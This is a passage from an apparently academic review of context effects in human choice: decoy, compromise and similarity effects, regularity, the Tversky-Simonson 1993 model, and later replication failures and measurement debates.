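The nine-point figure is slightly too high. It appears to leave out the students who picked a decoy, since the number of answers for each product is a little below 153. Those students should count, because regularity concerns an option's share of all choices. Huber, Payne and Puto (1981) counted them in an earlier report with the same title, and the average gain there was 7 points.

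The other problem is that the study doesn't cleanly compare people who saw a decoy with people who never did. The baseline shares, measured without a decoy, come from the 102 students who took the second test, and they had seen a decoy for every product two weeks before. About half had seen a decoy that favoured one option and half a decoy that favoured the other, so their memories shouldn't have pushed the baseline far in either direction.

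We can test regularity without the baseline. If regularity holds, neither the $1.80 beer nor the $2.60 beer can have a larger share next to its own decoys than it would in a plain choice between the two. Their shares in the plain choice must add up to 100%, so their shares when each is the target can't add up to more than that. In the 1981 figures, these shares are 49% for the $1.80 beer and 69% for the $2.60 beer, which add up to 118%.

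| Product | Sum of the two options' shares, each as the target |
|---|---|
| Television sets | 126% |
| Cars | 121% |
| Beers | 118% |
| Restaurants | 116% |
| Film | 105% |
| Lotteries | 99% |

All of these answers come from the first test, and the students were grouped at random. Each share is based on about 76 students, so sampling error could easily produce the figure for film but is unlikely to explain the top four. The lotteries show no violation.

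The evidence from individual students is weaker. Ninety-three students answered both times, and the target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. In 109 cases, a student switched between the target and the competitor, choosing the target only when the decoy was present in 69 cases and only when it was absent in 40. If the decoy had no effect, the split should have been about even, and the difference is statistically significant. But a strict test of regularity must also include the eight cases in which a student chose the target from the pair and the decoy from the three options. The split is then 69 to 48, which is significant only at the 10% level. Both tests also treat a student's six answers as if they came from six different people.

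Huber and colleagues think the effect was smaller here because students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. That is plausible, but the decoys may also have changed few minds. About 22% of the answers changed between the two tests. Studies of repeated gambles found that people change their answers about that often even when the options stay the same, so most of the switching was probably ordinary wavering.

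### Why the result was a surprise

By the 1970s, psychologists had found violations of nearly every general condition on choice probabilities. In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only one that no experiment had yet contradicted. In a 1963 test with gambles by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, regularity held even though the constant-ratio rule failed.

The exceptions people had thought of were rather special. Huber and colleagues describe two from a 1974 paper by Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley. In one, a woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and doesn't want to see anyone else wearing hers. If the shop gets a second copy of one hat, she becomes more likely to buy the other. In the other, a diner never orders the most expensive dish on the menu, so adding a more expensive dish makes the one that used to be at the top acceptable. Both people care about something that depends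 on what other options are available, such as whether a hat is unique. Someone who wants a cheap beer or a good beer doesn't seem to have any such concern.

Dominated options also seemed harmless, because people could delete them first and then choose among the rest as if they had never been there. Luce had restricted his theory to menus without such options, and many later experiments left them out too. Huber and colleagues suggest this is why nobody had noticed the effect. In the earlier experiments, the new option was usually good enough to take a substantial share from the others, and this loss could hide a smaller gain. A decoy takes almost no share, so the gain becomes visible.

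The result also reverses the similarity effect. The decoy is usually closer to the target than to the competitor, so if it hurts either one, it should hurt the target. Elimination by aspects doesn't allow for a gain either, because it predicts no change, as the camera example showed.

In choices between just two options, a decoy poses no problem beyond Savage's example of the pony and the two bicycles, with the decoy as the plain bicycle. Models that allow for similarity can account for those choices, but not for the rise in the target's share when the decoy is added. A later section explains why no mixture of rankings can account for that rise.

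### Where the decoy has to be

A decoy can be worse than the target in several ways. Huber and colleagues tested four decoy positions, shown here for the $1.80 beer. Each gain is an average across products, but the products were not the same for every position. The researchers used the position that widens the range further only for lotteries, film and television sets, and the combined position only for beers, cars and restaurants.

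| Position | Price | Quality | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widens the range of quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Widens it further | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Adds a price between the other two | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Does both | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

A decoy in either of the first two positions may make the target's weakness look smaller by widening the range of quality. With only two beers available, the target's 20-point disadvantage in quality is the whole range. A decoy with a quality of 40 extends the range to 30 points. The third position involves price, the attribute on which the $1.80 beer is strong. A third price might draw attention to price or make the 80-cent gap feel bigger.

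Widening the range worked significantly better than adding a price, and the gain of 4 points could be due to chance. The target dominates the decoy in all four positions, so dominance alone isn't enough to raise the target's share reliably. The combined position may work less well because people have to check both attributes to see that the decoy is worse. With the $1.80 beer, it even lowered the beer's share from 43% to 35%.

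On average, decoys that widened the range further did not help more than decoys that widened it moderately, so the researchers concluded that the range can't be the whole explanation. But the data are thin, because the extreme position appears in only four of the 24 comparisons, and most of its average gain comes from one television set whose share rose from 25% to 62%. The average gain in the other three was about 6 points.

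Later work has not entirely settled whether extending the range has an effect. Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context* (1992), cite an experiment by Huber and Puto in which it had no significant effect. But a meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found range effects in the combined results of earlier studies. It also found that decoys raised the target's share when the target was the higher-quality brand, but typically not when it was the lower-quality brand. When the target was the lower-quality brand, the decoy still hurt the competitor more than the target, so the constant-ratio rule failed while regularity held.

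The 1981 figures for beers and restaurants fit this pattern. The better beer gained 12 points when it was the target, and the cheaper one gained 6. A five-star restaurant 25 minutes away gained 14 points, compared with 2 for a three-star restaurant five minutes away. However, a new experiment reported with the meta-analysis tested two groups of people, and the asymmetry was reversed in the less traditional group, so it may depend on who is choosing.

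Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, tried a much larger set of positions. Participants first guessed the monthly rent of 500 homes from photographs, which showed how good each person thought each home was. They then picked the best deal from three homes. One was modest and cheap, one was better and more expensive, and the third could have any combination of ten levels of quality and ten levels of rent. The analysis covers 189 people whose answers were clearly not random.

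A third home that was worse than one of the first two on both counts made people favour that one over the other. When the third home was instead better than one of them on both counts, people favoured the other. These shifts averaged only about 3 to 5 points. They seemed larger when the third home was further from the other two, a pattern that the range idea predicts but that did not appear in the 1982 experiment. Every menu had three homes, so the experiment measures how the decoy's position changes the relative popularity of the other two, but does not directly test regularity.

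### Pens, paper towels and microwave ovens

Critics could object that few people choose beer from two numbers on a sheet of paper. Someone who doesn't know how much better a beer rated 70 tastes than one rated 50 may use the other options as a guide. Simonson and Tversky therefore used goods that people could inspect or already knew well. Most of their participants were again business students, and different people answered each version of a question.

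In one experiment, students learned that some of them would receive $6 and could trade it for a pen. The researchers kept this promise for a tenth of the participants. When the only pen on offer was an elegant Cross pen, 36% wanted to trade. Adding an unattractive pen from a lesser-known brand raised the Cross pen's share to 46%, although only 2% wanted the unattractive one. If this is right, a shop could sell a product to more people by also stocking a worse one.

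In another experiment, students inspected samples and chose between paper towels and facial tissues. One version added a clearly worse roll of towels, and the other added a clearly worse box of tissues. The good towels' share was 63% when the worse towels were included and 52% when the worse tissues were. The good tissues' share was 28% with the worse towels and 42% with the worse tissues.

| Target | Share without its decoy | Share with its decoy | t-statistic |
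|---|---|---|---|
| Cross pen | 36% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Good paper towels | 52% | 63% | 1.7 |
| Good facial tissues | 28% | 42% | 2.2 |
| Panasonic microwave oven | 43% | 60% | 1.9 |

Only the tissue result meets the usual standard of significance, a t-statistic of about 2. Simonson and Tversky call the paper-towel and oven results significant because they predicted the direction in advance and used a more lenient, one-sided test. That is defensible, but the pen result misses even the lenient standard. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) repeated the pen and paper-towel experiments in *The Limits of Attraction* and found no reliable gain in either.

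The paper goods are also weak evidence against regularity in particular. Nobody chose between just the good towels and the good tissues, so there is no baseline. The test used above for the beers can still be applied, but the two targets' shares add up to only 105%, and the excess over 100% is well within sampling error. The experiment does suggest that the constant-ratio rule fails, since the good towels were 2.3 times as popular as the good tissues in one version and 1.2 times as popular in the other.

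The strongest statistical result comes from an unpublished study by Payne, James Bettman and Simonson, in which people chose among bets and then played one of them for real money. Each person saw the same two bets twice, once with a decoy dominated by the first bet and once with a decoy dominated by the second. On average, a bet was 17% more popular when it dominated the decoy than when it didn't, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

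Simonson and Tversky also tried adding a better option that was out of stock. If it dominated one of the available options but not the other, contrast should have made the dominated one look worse. Sometimes it did, but in other cases the dominated option gained share or nothing changed. They suspect the reason for the shortage matters, since people may take it as a sign that the missing product is popular or unpopular.

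A shop can also try to increase a product's sales by adding an option that isn't strictly dominated. Huber and colleagues imagined a store that can't sell its $150 camel-hair jackets until it hangs a $250 one beside them. Simonson and Tversky report a similar real case. Williams-Sonoma sold a bread-making machine for $275 and later added a somewhat larger one for $429. Few people bought the larger machine, but sales of the original almost doubled. This is only an anecdote, because nobody knows how the original would have sold if the larger machine hadn't been added.

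The microwave oven experiment tests the same idea more carefully by controlling for the information a decoy might provide. A customer who sees a worse product at a similar price learns something about the market, and could reasonably use it in choosing. Simonson and Tversky therefore first asked everyone to study pictures and descriptions of five ovens. Then 60 people chose between a small Emerson and a medium-sized Panasonic, both at 35% off. Another 60 could also choose a larger Panasonic at only 10% off. Adding this option raised the medium-sized Panasonic's share from 43% to 60% and lowered the Emerson's from 57% to 27%. Both groups had already seen the larger oven, so the second group is unlikely to have learned anything new about the market from having it as an option.

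However, the larger Panasonic is not a true decoy, because it has more room inside and 13% of people chose it. It also made the medium-sized Panasonic the middle option in size and price, so some of the gain may have come from a preference for the middle rather than from the contrast with a worse deal.

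## Why do people favour the middle option, and how did Tversky and Simonson model it?

An experiment can separate a preference for the middle option from the appeal of a good deal only if the new option isn't obviously worse than the others.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that such an option would help its neighbour too. He reasoned that when people can't tell which option they would like best, they choose the one they can most easily justify. Someone who doesn't know whether a calculator's features or its reliability matters more will struggle to defend either extreme. The middle calculator offers some of each, and choosing it limits how badly she can go wrong. The middle option isn't the best at anything, which is a reason against it, but Simonson expected this to matter less. The *compromise effect* is the tendency of an option to gain share relative to a rival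 when a new option puts it in the middle.

One of Simonson's experiments used five calculators. Those with more functions were also more likely to develop a defect within two years. Each group of about 120 people saw three of the five.

| Functions | Chance of a defect | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 5% | | |
| 16 | 3% | 48% | 26% | |
| 24 | 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
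| 32 | 7% | | 29% | 40% |
| 40 | 9% | | | 24% |

In the first group, where the 16-function calculator was the middle option, it was about as popular as the 24-function one. In the second group, where it was at the end, only 37% of the people who chose one of these two picked it. The 24-function calculator lost share to the 32-function one in the same way. Both shifts are only just statistically significant, but they go against the similarity effect, which predicts that the 32-function calculator would take most of its choices from the 24-function one because the two are similar.

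In a cleaner experiment with calculator batteries, the third option was unavailable. Given two batteries, 43% of people chose a 14-hour battery with a 4% chance of corrosion over a 12-hour battery with a 2% chance. When the list also showed an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% chance, 60% chose the 14-hour one. When the list instead showed an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, only 34% did. Nobody could choose the unavailable batteries, so differences in taste can't explain the change. People might still have inferred something from the shortage, though.

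As Simonson had predicted, the effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. People who chose the middle option also tended to find the decision harder and to think about it in more detail, so they probably weren't choosing it just to avoid effort.

Simonson and Tversky repeated the test in 1992 with pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a shopping catalogue:

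| Camera | Price | Two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | | 21% |

The most expensive camera took its share from the cheapest. Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the 3000i rose from 50% to 72%. The researchers got the same result when everyone in another study looked over five cameras before choosing, so the effect doesn't depend on some people learning that a better camera exists. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, add that the compromise effect appears even when people see the three options first and the pairs afterwards. People may still be treating the range on offer as a clue to what would suit them, a possibility discussed in a later section.

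### What people with fixed rankings should do

Most people would guess that a top-of-the-line camera competes mainly with the mid-range one, and hardly at all with the basic one. Simonson and Tversky turned this guess into a condition called the *betweenness inequality*. If $y$ lies between $x$ and $z$ on every attribute, adding $z$ should not raise the share of $y$ relative to $x$:

$$\frac{p(y,\{x,y,z\})}{p(x,\{x,y,z\})+p(y,\{x,y,z\})} \le p(y,\{x,y\}).$$

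The same should hold when $x$ is the newcomer and $z$ the rival.

Fixed rankings alone don't guarantee this. Suppose everyone has a ranking and a fraction $q$ of people rank $z$ first. In that group a fraction $r$ prefer $y$ to $x$, and among everyone else a fraction $s$ do. When only $x$ and $y$ are available, the share of $y$ is

$$qr + (1-q)s.$$

When $z$ is added, the first group chooses it, and the share of $y$ relative to $x$ becomes $s$. The inequality therefore holds exactly when $r \ge s$, that is, when people whose favourite is $z$ prefer $y$ to $x$ at least as often as everyone else does.

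This ranking condition is easy to believe, since someone who wants the best camera in the shop would presumably choose the second best over the most basic. Simonson and Tversky call their conditions very plausible and report that data confirmed them.

In the camera experiment, $q$ was 21% and $s$ was 72%. If $r$ were zero, meaning everyone who took the top camera preferred the basic one to the middle one, the middle camera should have won 57% of the choices from the pair. A higher $r$ would raise that figure, but the middle camera actually won only 50%.

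The experiment is good evidence against the betweenness inequality but almost no evidence against regularity. The 22-point rise in the middle camera's relative share is much too large to be sampling error. The camera's overall share also rose, from 50% to 57%, when the third camera was added, which would violate regularity. But the two groups had only 106 and 115 people, so a seven-point difference is well within sampling error.

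### When only one extreme loses

The cameras don't reveal whether the compromise effect works in both directions, because nobody chose between the two more expensive ones. In an experiment with cassette players, Simonson and Tversky tested all three pairs:

| Player | Price | Cheapest two | Dearest two | Extremes only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | $39.99 | 45% | | 51% | 9% |
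| Mid-range Sony | $64.99 | 55% | 40% | | 48% |
| Top Sony | $149.99 | | 60% | 49% | 43% |

The Emerson and the top Sony were equally popular when they were the only two options. When the mid-range Sony was also available, the top Sony was nearly five times as popular as the Emerson. Adding the top Sony raised the mid-range Sony's share of the choices between it and the Emerson from 55% to 84%. Adding the Emerson raised the mid-range Sony's share against the top Sony from 40% to 53%, which could be chance. Simonson and Tversky call this pattern *polarisation*, where being at the extreme hurts the option with the lowest quality but not the one with the highest price.

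These figures also show the difference between the betweenness inequality and regularity more clearly than the camera figures do. Adding the top Sony to the cheaper two lowered the mid-range Sony's share from 55% to 48% and the Emerson's from 45% to 9%, so regularity holds for that comparison. A mixture of fixed rankings could produce these shares, but it would be a strange one, because only about 16% of the people who liked the top Sony best would prefer the mid-range Sony to the Emerson, compared with 84% of everyone else.

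Polarisation also appeared with binoculars, dental insurance and computers. When people chose between binoculars with a magnification of 7 for $20 and 17 for $44, the weaker pair got 45% of the choices. Adding a pair with a magnification of 12 for $28 cut that share to 12%. When the added pair cost $36 instead, the weakest pair's share fell to 5% and the strongest pair's rose from 55% to 71%. In five of seven such tests, adding a middle option raised the expensive option's share, which violates regularity, though some of the rises were tiny and each group had only about 40 to 60 people.

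Simonson and Tversky say they have no definite explanation for why low quality puts people off more than a high price does. They suggest that quality is the purpose of a purchase and price only the means, and that having three options makes people care even more about the purpose. Two further experiments fit this idea. People avoided the CD player with the worst sound and the bet with the lowest chance of winning, and they considered sound and the chance of winning to be the more important attributes.

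### Tradeoff contrast and extremeness aversion

Simonson and Tversky proposed two principles to explain all these results. One is *extremeness aversion*, a dislike of options at the ends of the range. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) defines it as the tendency for an option with extreme values to look less attractive than an otherwise equivalent option with moderate ones. Simonson and Tversky derive it from loss aversion, the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. An extreme option has a large advantage and a large disadvantage compared with the opposite extreme, while the middle option has only small ones compared with either. If people weigh disadvantages more heavily on both attributes, the middle option gains against both extremes. If they do so only for quality, the result is polarisation.

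The other principle, *tradeoff contrast*, concerns how much of one attribute a person must give up to get more of another. Suppose a computer with 960K of memory costs $1,200 and one with 640K costs $1,000. Whether $200 seems cheap for the extra memory depends on what memory costs in the other comparisons the shopper has made. The attraction effect is an extreme case, in which a decoy makes the target look like a bargain.

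An experiment with gasoline shows that being in the middle isn't enough to make people favour an option. People chose among 87-octane gasoline at $1.01 a gallon, 93-octane at $1.21, and 90-octane at either $1.08 or $1.14.

| Share of the 90-octane fuel | At $1.08 | At $1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Against 87 octane, two fuels on offer | 61% | 42% |
| Against 87 octane, three fuels on offer | 70% | 32% |
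| Against 93 octane, two fuels on offer | 68% | 67% |
| Against 93 octane, three fuels on offer | 88% | 44% |

The 90-octane fuel was in the middle at both prices, but adding a third fuel raised its relative share only at the lower price. At $1.08, the first three points of octane cost 7 cents and the next three cost 13, so the middle fuel was the best deal of the three. At $1.14, it was the worst. A parallel experiment with computers had the same result. On average, the middle option gained 15 percentage points of relative share when it was a good deal and lost 15 when it was a poor one. All eight separate comparisons went in the predicted direction, but only three were statistically significant.

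Tradeoff contrast accounts for both the losses at $1.14 and the gains at $1.08. Extremeness aversion can't explain the losses. The similarity effect can, since each new fuel resembles the middle one more than the far one, but it can't explain the gains.

### Earlier choices matter too

Options that people considered earlier can influence a choice in the same way as options on the current menu. Simonson and Tversky call this *background contrast*. In one experiment, people chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. One group first made three choices in which each extra coupon cost them $5 in cash, while the other group made three in which it cost $15. Both groups then made the same two choices, in which an extra coupon cost $10. In these later choices, people who had seen the $5 coupons chose the gift with more cash 73% of the time, compared with 47% for people who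 had seen the $15 ones.

The result was similar for computers. When extra memory had cost $4 per K in the earlier choices, 52% of people later chose the computer with more memory at $2 per extra K. When it had cost 50 cents per K, only 18% did. The effect also appeared after a single earlier choice in another version of the experiment, where the figures were 62% and 32%.

A shopper could reasonably learn the going price of memory from the earlier computers, but people's choices of gifts are harder to justify. If a coupon is worth exactly $10 to someone, seeing a $5 coupon she can no longer have shouldn't change that. The choices were not entirely hypothetical, because the researchers drew one participant at random to receive a gift he or she had picked.

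A utility that varies only with the current menu can accommodate the compromise and attraction effects but not background contrast. Both groups faced identical menus at the end, so such a utility would predict identical choices.

### The 1993 model

Tversky and Simonson's model, published in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, therefore has two parts, one for the background and one for the menu. As Rieskamp and colleagues set it out, the value of option $x$ on menu $M$ is

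$$V(x,M) = \sum_k \beta_k v_k(x) + \theta \sum_{\substack{y \in M \\ y \ne x}} R(x,y).$$

The first sum is an ordinary weighted total. Each attribute $k$ has a value $v_k(x)$ and a weight $\beta_k$, and earlier experience can change the weights. For example, someone who has just seen expensive memory may give memory more weight. The second sum compares $x$ with each of the other options on the menu, and the constant $\theta$ sets how much these comparisons count. The person chooses the option with the highest total. If $\theta$ is zero and the weights stay the same, the model reduces to ordinary value maximisation.

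The term $R(x,y)$ is the relative advantage of $x$ over $y$:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\text{adv}(x,y)}{\text{adv}(x,y) + \text{dis}(x,y)}.$$

Here $\text{adv}(x,y)$ adds up the differences on the attributes where $x$ is better. The term $\text{dis}(x,y)$ adds up the differences on the attributes where $x$ is worse, after a function $\delta$ enlarges each one. Because $\delta$ is convex, doubling a disadvantage more than doubles its impact.

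In one example, three options have attribute values (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), the attributes have equal weights, and a disadvantage of size $t$ counts as $t + t^2$. The weighted totals are equal, so only the comparisons between options affect the choice.

- The middle option is one point better than each extreme on one attribute and one point worse on the other. The disadvantage counts as 2, so its relative advantage over each is 1/(1+2), or 1/3. Each extreme has the same relative advantage over the middle.
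- Each extreme is two points better than the other on one attribute and two points worse on the other. The disadvantage counts as 6, so the relative advantage is 2/(2+6), or 1/4.

When only two options are available, they have equal relative advantages, so the choice is a tie. When all three are available, the middle option's relative advantages add up to 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.667 and each extreme option's add up to 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583, so the middle option wins for any positive $\theta$.

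The middle option wins because large disadvantages count disproportionately more than small ones. Loss aversion alone would not produce this result. If every disadvantage counted double, whatever its size, all the relative advantages would be 1/3 and the three options would tie.

The same formula produces the attraction effect. Suppose a decoy at (2,1) replaces the middle option, so that the target (3,1) dominates the decoy but the competitor (1,3) doesn't. The target has no disadvantage against the decoy, so its relative advantage is 1, the highest possible. The competitor's relative advantage over the decoy is only 2/(2+2), or 1/2. With the comparison between target and competitor included, their relative advantages sum to 1.25 for the target and 0.75 for the competitor. The target can therefore be chosen even if its weighted total is somewhat lower and it would lose a direct choice against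 the competitor.

### Do people compare every pair?

Some direct evidence supports comparisons of this kind. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), which presents a later model built on them, cites eye-tracking studies in which people typically compare two options at a time on one attribute. The 1993 formula doesn't quite match this behaviour, since it combines all of a pair's attributes before calculating the relative advantage.

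A simpler rule can also produce the compromise effect. In their 1992 paper, Simonson and Tversky sketched a version in which people measure each option from the lowest level of each attribute on the menu, and each further step up counts for less. In the example, the middle option is one step above the lowest level on both attributes, and each extreme is two steps above it on one attribute and at the lowest level on the other. If $n$ steps are worth $\sqrt{n}$, the middle option scores 2 and the extremes each score 1.41, but any two of the options still tie when offered alone.

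Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan tested both kinds of model against data. *Extending Compromise Models* summarises their findings. Models that allow for the menu predicted choices better than standard value maximisation, and models with a single reference point did better than those in which every option is a reference point for every other. The second finding is evidence against the 1993 formula, but not against the general idea that people judge an option by its position on the menu.

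### Why the model can't produce the similarity effect

A more basic problem appears when the new option is nearly a copy of an old one. Suppose (1,3) and (3,1) tie, and we add (0.9, 3.1). The similarity effect requires the new option to hurt (1,3), which it closely resembles, more than (3,1). In the model, (1,3) moves ahead instead. It differs so little from the new option that the squared term hardly matters, and it has a relative advantage of 0.48 over that option. (3,1), which is further away, has a relative advantage of only 0.24.

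No other convex function would help. For options with equal and opposite differences of size $t$, the relative advantage is

$$\frac{t}{t+\delta(t)} = \frac{1}{1+\delta(t)/t}.$$

Convexity makes $\delta(t)/t$ grow with $t$, so an option always gains more from a close neighbour than from a distant one. The middle option therefore wins in the first example, because it has two close neighbours and each extreme has only one. Roe and colleagues prove that the inequality that produces the compromise effect also rules out the similarity effect. If $\delta$ is linear, the model produces neither effect.

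Their proof compares the values that one set of weights gives to the options. A group of people with different weights could still show a similarity effect, as in the mixed logit model, but the effect would then come entirely from differences in taste, and the comparisons between options would weaken it.

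## How reliable are the three effects?

In most of the experiments covered so far, people imagined buying a product described only by two numbers, such as a price and a quality score. Real shoppers can usually look at a television's picture or taste a drink. In 2014, two groups of researchers reported that the attraction effect mostly disappears when people can do this.

### Options people can see or taste

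Frederick and colleagues, who also failed to reproduce the pen and paper-towel results, ran 19 comparisons with options that people could taste, see in a picture or read about in words. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some of them also tasted grape Kool-Aid at half strength. Six of the results show the range:

| Target | Decoy | Target's share without the decoy | Target's share with the decoy | Decoy's share |
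|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large apartment | Similar apartment with a dirty window | 43% | 48% | 2% |
| Cherry Kool-Aid | Diluted cherry | 47% | 48% | 8% |
| Very nice hotel room, $180 | Less nice room, $180 | 70% | 67% | 13% |
| Spearmint Altoids | Ginger Altoids | 55% | 49% | 6% |
| Grape Kool-Aid | Diluted grape | 53% | 39% | 6% |
| Volvic water | Duck Fart Spring Water | 70% | 52% | 2% |

The target's share rose in three of the 19 comparisons, never by more than 5 percentage points, and fell in 14. On average it fell by about 6 points, and about 6% of people chose the decoy, so the competitor's share hardly changed. This pattern looks like an ordinary similarity effect.

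Only the bottled water result was statistically significant. Volvic's share fell 18 points, and almost nobody chose the decoy, so most of the people who left Volvic chose the competitor. Frederick and colleagues call this a *repulsion effect*, the reverse of the attraction effect.

An apple and an orange differ from two beers in other ways besides not being described with numbers. To isolate the role of numbers, the researchers also showed people the same kinds of options in two formats. Some people saw a gamble's chance of winning as a percentage, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, people saw either a score for picture quality or a sample image.

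| Target | Numbers, no decoy | Numbers, decoy | Picture, no decoy | Picture, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | 14% | 28% | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | 21% | 37% | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | 33% | 57% | 53% | 35% |

All three gains with numbers are statistically significant. With pictures, the decoy made almost no difference to the gambles and seemed to hurt the television, though that last result could be chance. When about 4,000 people answered a similar question online, the gain with numbers recurred but the harm with pictures didn't.

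The pictures also made the target more popular even without a decoy. In both gambles, adding a decoy to the version with numbers raised the target's share to about what it was in the wheel version without one. The format may therefore have changed how good the target looked, as well as how people compared it with the decoy. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the televisions. They took the quality scores from other people's average ratings of the images, and an individual might see the images differently.

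Frederick and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on magazine subscriptions. Ran Kivetz, Oded Netzer and V. Srinivasan had offered MBA students a web subscription or a more expensive one that included print. When a print-only subscription was added at the same price as the combined one, the combined one's share rose from 43% to 72%. Dan Ariely described an even larger rise, from 32% to 84%, in *Predictably Irrational*. But the original experiment had only 59 students. When Frederick and colleagues asked about 260 people at a picnic, the combined subscription's share fell from 26% to 23%, and among 2,003 web users it fell from 25% to 21%. The web users are weaker evidence, because 18% of those who saw the print-only option chose it, so either they weren't paying attention or they didn't think it was worse.

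The researchers found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words. They found none in the other 27 tests, where at least one attribute had no number.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, using 23 types of product. Only 11 attempts worked reliably, significantly fewer than they expected from the statistical power of their studies. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, they found the effect no more often than chance would produce it. Across all 91 attempts, chance alone would produce four or five successes at the usual 5% level, so 11 successes are evidence that the effect exists but often fails to appear.

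### Were these fair tests?

Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that many of these failures were to be expected, because a decoy has little influence if people care much more about something else or are unlikely to notice that the target beats it. He thought that most of Yang and Lynn's studies were not proper tests, and that the effect often appears in well-designed studies and in real life, especially when price is one of the attributes. Huber, Payne and Puto made a similar argument in their reply. They expected the effect mainly when people can easily see the dominance and don't already have a firm preference between the target and the competitor.

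These conditions are reasonable, and they fit the fruit and the drinks well. A mouldy orange is obviously worse than a fresh one, but most people already know whether they would like an apple or an orange, so adding a mouldy orange gives them no reason to reconsider.

The conditions explain the gamble results less well. Hardly anyone chose the dominated gamble in either format, so people apparently noticed that it was worse. In another experiment, people who saw the wheels estimated the chances of winning at 71% and 28% on average, when the true figures were 73% and 28%. It is also hard to see why people would have firmer preferences about a wheel than about a percentage.

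Anna Trendl and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose among films listed by title and found no attraction effect. But people often have firm tastes in films, so this result fits both sides of the dispute.

The attraction effect can occur without numbers. In the three experiments in Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), people chose from points on a scatterplot. Two produced the effect and the third was inconclusive. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, also found it with pictures when the visible attributes differed in amount rather than in kind. This suggests that the effect depends on how easily people can compare amounts. People can see at a glance that one bar is a little shorter than another, but they can't as easily judge how much worse one hotel room's decor is than another's.

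### The target's relative share

Many recent experiments don't include a plain choice between the target and the competitor. Instead, people see the same two options with a decoy that favours one of them, and then with a decoy that favours the other. Researchers then calculate the *relative choice share of the target*, or RST, a measure associated with Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp (2014), in *Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models*:

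$$\text{RST} = \frac{\text{choices of the target}}{\text{choices of the target} + \text{choices of the competitor}}.$$

Each option is the target on one of the two menus, so a general preference for one of them cancels out in the average. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and the decoys have no effect. The target's relative share is then 70% when A is the target and 30% when B is, which averages 50%. An average above 50% indicates an attraction effect, and one below it indicates a repulsion effect.

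Researchers can get the average wrong if they pool all the choices. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) gives an example. Someone chooses the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times on one menu, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times on the other. The target's relative shares are 60% and 40%, which average 50%, so there is no overall effect. But pooling gives 40 target choices out of 75, or 53%, because the first menu contributes more choices. Averaging the two shares with equal weight avoids the problem.

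Even a correct relative share doesn't show whether regularity fails. Suppose two options start at 50% each, and a decoy takes 20% of all choices, entirely from the competitor. The target still has 50% and the competitor now has 30%, so the target's relative share rises to 62.5% even though it hasn't gained any choices. Castillo points out that researchers have used "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which violates regularity.

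Katsimpokis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the attraction effect by the target's share of *all* choices. If this share averages more than 50% over the two menus, the two shares add up to more than 100% and regularity fails, as in the beer example. When the researchers applied their measures to five published studies with 738 participants, the conclusion changed in at least a quarter of the cases.

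### Numbers, graphs and the order of options

The largest recent test is *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For a registered report, a journal accepts the study's plan before the researchers collect the data, so it can't favour studies with striking results. About 2,000 of the 2,293 participants chose from three options, and the rest chose from two.

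The options were highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars, each with two attributes. For example, one laptop scored 8.2 out of 10 for battery life and 4.8 for portability, and the competitor scored 5.2 and 7.9. The decoy scored 7.0 and 4.1, worse than the first laptop on both attributes, which made the first laptop the target. Each person made 12 choices, six from tables of numbers and six from bar graphs. One layout made it easy to compare a single attribute across the options, and the other encouraged people to look at each option as a whole. The researchers also used all six orders of target, competitor and decoy.

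The table gives the target's relative share. It separates highlighters and paper towels from apartments, laptops and cars because the first two goods came from an earlier study that had found strong effects. The column for all goods also includes the shoes.

| Condition | All goods | Highlighters and paper towels | Apartments, laptops and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 62.3% | 66.1% | 58.6% |
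| Bar graphs | 58.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| Layout by attribute | 60.3% | 63.6% | 57.6% |
| Layout by option | 60.2% | 63.4% | 57.9% |
| Decoy, target, competitor | 66.1% | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| Competitor, target, decoy | 61.2% | 63.7% | 59.6% |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 60.9% | 62.7% | 57.8% |
| Competitor, decoy, target | 60.0% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| Decoy, competitor, target | 57.2% | 61.8% | 54.1% |
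| Target, competitor, decoy | 56.1% | 59.0% | 53.8% |

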